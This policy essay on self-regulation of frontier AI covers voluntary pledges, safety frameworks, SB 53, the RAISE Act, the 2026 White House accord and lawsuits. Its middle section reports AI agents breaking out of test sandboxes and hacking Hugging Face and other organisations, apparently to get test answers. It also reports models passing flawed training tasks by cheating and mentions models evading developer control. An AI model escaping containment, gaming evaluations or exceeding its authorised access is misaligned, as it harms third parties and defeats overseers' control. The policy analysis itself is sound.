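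An industry institute also cannot make up for a regulator that hesitates. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to close it. Senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel reactor vessel.

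INPO's influence over the industry may be weakening. It still had about 300 staff and 60 people on loan in January 2026, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. But Camacho reported in April that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was "too early" to commit. Many of the newcomers are years away from running a reactor, so their hesitation may not last. The NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer state inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, but that argument will not apply to newcomers that stay out of the scheme.

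The oil industry had plenty of expertise too, but it let its lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, write its safety standards. The institute campaigned against stricter regulation while it wrote standards for offshore drilling, many of which the government adopted as official rules. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". Between 2004 and 2009, the rate of fatal accidents per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both.

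### The broker's model and the proposal to copy it for AI

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the industry. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and disciplines them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Americans call such a body a self-regulatory organisation, although the arrangement is a form of co-regulation.

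The state's role in regulating the securities industry has grown. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, quotes the original idea from the 1930s that the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled", and hope never to use it. Self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and change the industry's rules and to enforce the law directly.

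In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The banks badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns and other banks had run into trouble, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

In 2026 several influential people proposed a FINRA for the most capable AI models. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed the idea in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor. In early September, the Washington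 Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) reported that the administration was still considering it.

Critics object to the idea for different reasons. The Washington Examiner had itself published a case for abolishing such organisations a year earlier, calling them an "administrative state inside the administrative state" that exercises public power without public accountability. The free-market Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects on constitutional grounds. Participants in a discussion on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, said that other countries may distrust an American standard-setter funded by the companies it judges.

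The comparison with brokers is also weaker than it looks. FINRA supervises thousands of firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. A body for frontier AI might get most of its money and expertise from three or four companies. FINRA also deals largely with familiar misconduct, such as misleading clients or misusing their money, while there is no agreed test yet for whether an AI model is safe enough to release. An industry body can write detailed rules and run inspections, but how much risk the public should bear is a political decision, and companies with a stake in it should not make it.

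The best reply is that a fast and expert public agency is not a realistic alternative. *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026), a George Washington University law paper, argues that Congress is slow and divided, and that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge an agency's rules. Technical standards for AI will need frequent revision, and an industry-funded body could revise them sooner than an agency could. In his April article for Lawfare, Thomas also argues that AI safety is a collective action problem. If every developer has to run the same tests before a release, no developer loses customers by running them. In the model, this shared requirement lowers *c*, but even a large fine for a single company would not.

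Supporters do not propose to give industry the final word either. In the Cato Institute's version, independent technical organisations would develop the tests and accredited evaluators would apply them, with a public agency as a backstop. This answers much of the objection about accountability if the agency has enough expertise of its own to notice when a test is too easy. An agency that relied on the industry body for all its technical knowledge would struggle to overrule it.

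### What has made self-regulation work, and what AI companies have

Andrew King, who had studied Responsible Care with Lenox, says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to face a threat from the state or campaigners, have someone impartial check compliance, and give members a forum in which to revise the rules. The cases above suggest that self-regulation also works better when the companies are few and share the damage if one fails, when the rules require results that outsiders can measure, and when competitors cannot profit by staying out.

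Frontier AI developers clearly meet one of these conditions, because there are few enough of them to gather in one room, as the nuclear executives did. The thousands of companies that build hiring tools or chatbots on top of their models are too many for that, and an American body would have little power over developers abroad.

AI companies also face an outside threat, though an unusual one. According to Liu's *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), an executive order in June 2026 set up the first federal review of frontier models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Three states have also passed laws on developers' safety frameworks. For Ayres and Braithwaite, the threat of harsher state action works because a company can see how to avoid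 it. A company that does not know why the government might block its model has less reason to expect that good behaviour will help.

The risk of shared damage is a weaker motive for self-regulation in AI than in nuclear power. A grave accident could bring strict regulation down on every AI developer, but after an ordinary scandal customers may simply move to a competitor. Nuclear operators competed little with one another, while AI companies race to release their models, so waiting for a test can put a company at a serious disadvantage. AI companies also suffer less of the direct harm. A meltdown destroys the operator's own reactor, but a developer whose model helps a criminal defraud pensioners still has the model and may never hear of the crime.

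Measurement is the condition they are furthest from meeting. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was not working because the law required every chemical plant of any size, member or not, to report its toxic releases. They concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual firms and impose sanctions. No comparable public register records how often AI models cause or nearly cause harm. AI companies have made many safety pledges, but without such data an outsider would struggle to tell which companies keep them.

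## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

The leading AI companies have signed three joint sets of safety promises since 2023, two with the White House and one at a summit in Seoul. No law required them to sign, and none of the three documents set a penalty for breaking a promise. Many signatories have also published safety frameworks, their plans for finding and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks contain the companies' most specific promises, but each company can change its own framework.

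### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Before releasing a model, they would have staff and outsiders try to make it behave in harmful or unintended ways (red-teaming). They would share information about risks with each other and with governments, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies would also work on ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

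Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Some other promises were so loose that a company could hardly break them. A firm that funds any research on bias, for example, can say that it prioritizes it. Critics objected at once. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that the government should regulate in the public interest instead of "compromising with companies". An article in Tech Policy Press called for agreed consequences for companies that fell short, without which the pledges might be "little more than a self-governance thought experiment".

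The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to a report on the news platform Nordot. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state when a risk would become intolerable, how the company would keep risks below that level, and what it would do if it couldn't. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model. Under the text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies also agreed to assign people and money to this work and to keep checking whether their safeguards were adequate. But each company could choose its own thresholds, so two signatories could meet the commitments with very different levels of caution.

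### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, tests each new model for it, and says which safeguards a model with that capability needs before work can continue. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area it sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as High for cyberattacks if, for example, it could carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It counts as Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development because it could do damage from inside the company.

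Testers then try to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, for instance by setting it hacking exercises. A model that succeeds has the ability, but failure doesn't prove that a model lacks it, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought it out. Companies therefore sometimes act before they are sure. In May 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction.

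A safety framework can delay a company's work. Fortune (2026) reported in August that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold, at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. Frameworks are meant to prompt such pauses, and a company that treated its framework as publicity would have had little reason to announce the result. But OpenAI had set the threshold itself, and it was also up to OpenAI to judge when the new controls were good enough. It has since released a model under the Astra name.

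Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership may accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI also interprets the framework itself. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied (Fortune, 2026). A California law now holds large developers to the frameworks they publish; if the framework had been purely voluntary, the dispute would have ended with OpenAI's reply.

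Companies can also change their own rules, and some have loosened them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change publicly and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise much. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an unconditional promise, in place since 2023, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. In exchange, it undertook to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

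Both changes reflect the extra cost of a rule that does not bind competitors, which grows as the competitors catch up.

Other changes have made the frameworks stricter. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended its rules on models that might resist human control. OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the incidents of summer 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

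### Which promises the companies kept

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. It uses a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight commitments and looks for public evidence that each company did what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

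The study's scores measure how much of a company's compliance outsiders can see. A company that scores zero on securing its model weights may still guard them well but publish nothing about it, and there are good reasons not to describe defences in detail. Even so, a public promise is of limited use if people cannot find out whether the company keeps it. The study recommends that companies disclose what they have done in a form that others can verify.

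The record on the Seoul commitments is also mixed. Several signatories missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had only a draft by then and published its final version in August. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent. Google said it was honouring its commitments. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, graded eight developers on their safety practices. The best overall grade was a C+, and no developer got higher than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

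These assessments depend heavily on published documents. In the summer of 2026 the public learned of several failures that no published framework would have revealed.

### The incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The tests were supposed to take place in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. In the cases that Anthropic and Meta first disclosed, an outside firm's test environment was open to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to break out.

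The first public disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases and encouraged other developers to search their records too.

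The news site The Information reported the Meta incident before the company issued a statement, according to Shepparton News. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". On American public radio, Huo (2026) called the company's statement "very brief and vague".

Most regulators seem to have had no better sources than the public did. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report certain serious incidents, but a California official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the duty to report was at best doubtful, largely because most categories in these laws require actual injury or very large damage. OpenAI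 therefore told the public more than the law clearly required.

OpenAI also decided how far outsiders could investigate. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, examined the attack with the company's permission. Mission Local reports that their access covered 18 days from late June, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The researchers could describe what the agents had done, but not whether managers had ignored warnings. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks.

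More cases emerged. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, many of them not yet public. The figure is a poor measure of danger because it includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm. It does show how much of the relevant information only the companies had.

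The summer's events offer some support for self-regulation. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, then published what it found. But the first warning came from a company that happened to notice a break-in, and journalists revealed other cases. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer that discloses little can attract less scrutiny than one that discloses a lot. Relying on voluntary reports therefore gives companies a reason to search less thoroughly for problems.

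### The White House accord of September 2026

By September, politicians were asking for different remedies. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta in August calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Three state legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six companies chose a voluntary agreement.

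The signatories of the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the earlier pledges, are not among the six. The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of control:

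1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
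4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

In a hacking test like those of the summer, the first layer might be an alarm that stops the model when it tries to leave the sandbox. The internal team would check before the test that the sandbox was closed, and the auditor would try to establish whether the alarm was reliable. If the alarm failed, people other than the managers responsible for the test would tell the directors. This could matter a great deal at a company whose executives dismiss warnings from their own staff.

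The accord goes further than the 2023 pledges, which promised outside tests of models but no regular audit of the company's controls. It adds less to current practice, since some of the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, as NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes. Auditors under the accord are supposed to check whether the controls work, which is better than the chemical industry's audits of management systems, but the text gives no measure of success.

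Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord, which creates no new legal requirements. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public or an authority about a failed audit. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". But a committee that could not demand documents or impose fines would depend on the companies' cooperation.

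Trump said the companies are "really going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The American nuclear industry shows that this can work, but its operators inspect each other's plants. The AI companies have agreed only to meet regularly and develop common standards, and they can't do much policing if they can't see what their competitors are doing.

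### A useful start or an inadequate substitute

The signatories present the accord as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said "this is a start", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the same words. The text says that it may make sense over time "to codify these steps into laws and regulations". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

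The best argument for this view is that nobody yet knows which controls work. The summer's failures occurred in test environments, which few people outside the companies had considered a serious danger. A law written a year earlier might well have focused on the wrong risks, and Congress would have been slow to correct it. If the companies try out audits first, legislators can later require the useful ones.

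Critics reply that a company can abandon a voluntary control as soon as it becomes expensive. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. Two articles from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had made similar arguments before the accord. Tom Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* argues for ensuring that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. The other article advises governments to accept the standards body that companies had proposed, but to make its standards enforceable. This would keep much of the flexibility that supporters value, because industry would still help write the details.

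Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objects that the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. This is the most important objection, because a company has too little reason to prevent damage that falls on others, even if its executives sincerely worry about the risk.

Much depends on whether legislation follows, and the accord's supporters disagree about that. Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as "mission accomplished", in the words of Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump promised on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle" the technology. The 2023 pledges were also meant to last only until Congress passed a law on the same subjects, but three years later it had not passed one.

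The accord is useful as a trial of controls that may later become law, but it is a weak replacement for a law because it provides no inspector and no penalties. Other authorities put some pressure on the companies, including the states with AI safety laws and the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but the accord gives none of them a role.

### What one company can achieve by waiting

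None of the accord's four layers requires a company to slow down, but on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would do so. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

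Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones, so the wait delays one source of faster progress.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from a model of AI progress, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor for the delay to give the world close to six extra weeks. Competitors keep training while Anthropic waits, and Anthropic may recover part of the lost time because its own research continues.

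A pause can make a company's own models safer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one in April, when the company stopped changing its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for about a month. Staff found problems in more than a tenth of the environments in use, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and put these back only after repairing them. Anthropic believes that this work may have prevented worse incidents, but admits that some flawed environments still slipped through. Its models had still entered other organisations' systems. The evidence for the benefit comes partly from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks. In simulations, that model behaved much worse than the company's ordinary ones.

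The same post distinguishes one company's decision to put safety before speed from pacing across the whole industry. Anthropic can make that decision alone, but it says that industry-wide pacing requires coordination between government and industry. The case for one company's restraint is stronger if competitors copy it, and OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September, after its own incidents. Each company still chose when to stop and when to resume. To wait for one another, they would need to know that the others had stopped, and they have no agreed way to check.

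## Laws that hold companies to their own safety plans and promises

A legislature can make a company's safety plan binding without writing any technical rules. The law requires the company to write and publish a plan, follow it and report certain failures, and it lets a public authority seek a penalty if the company does not comply. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

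A company might promise in its safety plan that outside experts will test every new model for the ability to help build biological weapons, then release a model without the test. The state could prove that the company broke its plan just by comparing what the company wrote with what it did, whereas proving that the model was dangerous would require a great deal of expert evidence.

This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that no authority in California approves a safety framework before the company starts using it.

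### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025).

The act applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The heaviest duties fall only on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic information about each new model. These thresholds are fairly easy to check, but they don't measure danger. A company that trains a capable model with less computation, for instance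 by using the outputs of a stronger one, may fall outside the act.

A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, and how it checks that they are adequate before release. It must cover the use of outside evaluators, protection of model weights, incident response, internal governance and the use of recognised standards. The company must also describe how it manages risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around its controls, a requirement that looks far-sighted after the summer of 2026.

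"Catastrophic risk" here covers only cases where a frontier model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A framework can therefore leave out discrimination in hiring, or bad medical advice to one user at a time.

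The company must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

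Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers catastrophic harm that has occurred. It also covers the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers can fall outside the definition, as a California official concluded about the attack on Hugging Face.

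Outsiders rarely notice a false or missing report, so the act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. The company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. A programmer in another department who finds a problem does not get this particular protection.

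Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the publication, compliance and reporting duties. The maximum is 1 million dollars per violation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally harsher, with penalties of up to 10 million dollars for a first offence and 30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely tracks California's SB 53 in many respects.

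| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | 500 million dollars | 500 million dollars |
| Duty to publish a framework and follow it | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
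| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |

The final text also lacks the outside audits that earlier drafts contained, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* points out. Its main advantage over California's law is the new office, which can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Fees from large developers will help fund the office. Staff who read every framework each year could learn to tell a serious plan from an empty one. California, by contrast, assigned its incident reports to an agency that mainly handles earthquakes, fires and floods.

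### A first accusation under SB 53

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. The company promised to assess each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each area, and each tier would have its own safeguards.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then read the safety reports on OpenAI's next major models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and found no tiers in any of them. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the accusation in September. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, that the Preparedness Framework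 remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

That reply is weaker because the two documents do not cover the same risks. A company may have good reasons to keep one internal method and describe it in different terms for regulators, but if it promises them an assessment that the method does not include, someone still has to carry out that assessment. A court might still find that OpenAI did the assessment but failed to publish the tiers, which would be a much less serious breach.

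Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and no penalty has become public so far. OpenAI had opposed the act, but in August the company said it should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### When a safety claim becomes a promise to consumers

A company's public statements can bind it even where no law requires a safety plan. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

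The commission has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Its 2012 order against Facebook settled charges that the company had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The order carried no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. But companies can be fined for breaking an order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay 5 billion dollars for breaking that one. The FTC could treat a false safety claim the same way, even if no law required the company to make it, by first issuing an order and then seeking heavy penalties if the company broke it.

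On 30 September, a day after the White House accord was signed, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC was investigating AI companies. On 14 October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over evidence. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. These details come from a source who spoke to the news site Axios, whose report is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The marketing materials matter because a deception case must be based on something the company told the public. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety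 probe*). The FTC is using these demands to gather evidence and may never bring a case.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. In the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after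 the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

The older laws suit this case better than SB 53 in some ways. They do not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and they let a court order a company to change how it works, while SB 53 mainly provides for a limited fine. The public nuisance claim also fills a gap in the law on deception because it concerns the danger itself. Hugging Face was not a customer who had relied on OpenAI's assurances, and it would have suffered the same break-in if OpenAI had published nothing about safety.

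Private groups have sued too. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accused OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. The suit cites another state law, also in force since January 2026, that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). The groups may struggle to get their case heard on the merits, because private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property themselves.

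### The problem of the weak plan

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says of companies under SB 53 that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The law lists the subjects that a company's safety framework must cover, but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A company can cover a subject by promising only to "consider appropriate mitigations", but the attorney general has something to enforce only if the promise is precise, such as a promise to stop a release if a model passes a particular test.

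The law may therefore penalise companies for being candid. A lawyer who reviews a draft framework has good reason to remove numbers, deadlines and the word "always". The FTC's power over deception creates a similar incentive, since a company that says little about safety makes few claims that could turn out to be false. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to address listed subjects, but they can still be vague and can loosen their plans later. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The act allows such changes if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons.

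The fine does little to correct this. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, 1 million dollars is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading companies it is far less. In the earlier example of a 20 million dollar test, a 1 million dollar fine would raise the company's expected loss from skipping the test by only 0.1 million, to 10.1 million. Publication could matter more, because outsiders who can read the plan may discover more breaches. In the same example, a one in two chance of discovery was enough to make the company run the test. But publication works only if customers, investors or politicians care enough about the breach to hurt the company's reputation.

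Regulators may also lack the knowledge to judge a plan. A lawyer can see that a promised risk tier is missing, but needs expert help to judge whether the test behind the tier was sound. Even basic facts can be hard to get, and SB 53 gives California no inspectors to check them on site. OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the complaint accuses it of refusing to give details about all the incidents and of answering subpoenas largely with public material. Separately, a coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

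Supporters of this kind of law can point out that a fixed technical rule would soon be out of date. Tests that challenged models in 2024 are useless for those of 2026, and a company can replace a test in its framework in weeks. SB 53's record supports this argument. The act required companies to manage models in internal use but let them decide how, and that duty covered the setting in which the summer's failures occurred. By contrast, legislators defined a reportable incident in detail, and their definition did not cover the most important case of the year. The flexible duty did not prevent the attack, but it gave the state a relevant requirement to enforce.

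Disclosure also helps people outside government. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with its safety reports without a subpoena. Rival companies, insurers and journalists can make the same comparison and see which developer has the vaguest plan. Over time, this scrutiny could lead companies to improve weak plans, especially if legislators turn the best common practices into minimum requirements. Disclosure helps less with anything that happens only inside a company, because outsiders who could see that the tiers were missing could not have seen an open sandbox.

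A law that holds companies to their own safety plans and promises is most useful while nobody knows which precautions work, because it produces evidence and punishes plain dishonesty. It is a poor way to decide how much risk to allow. For the most serious dangers, a regulator would need the power to reject a plan that is too weak.

### The attempt to override state laws

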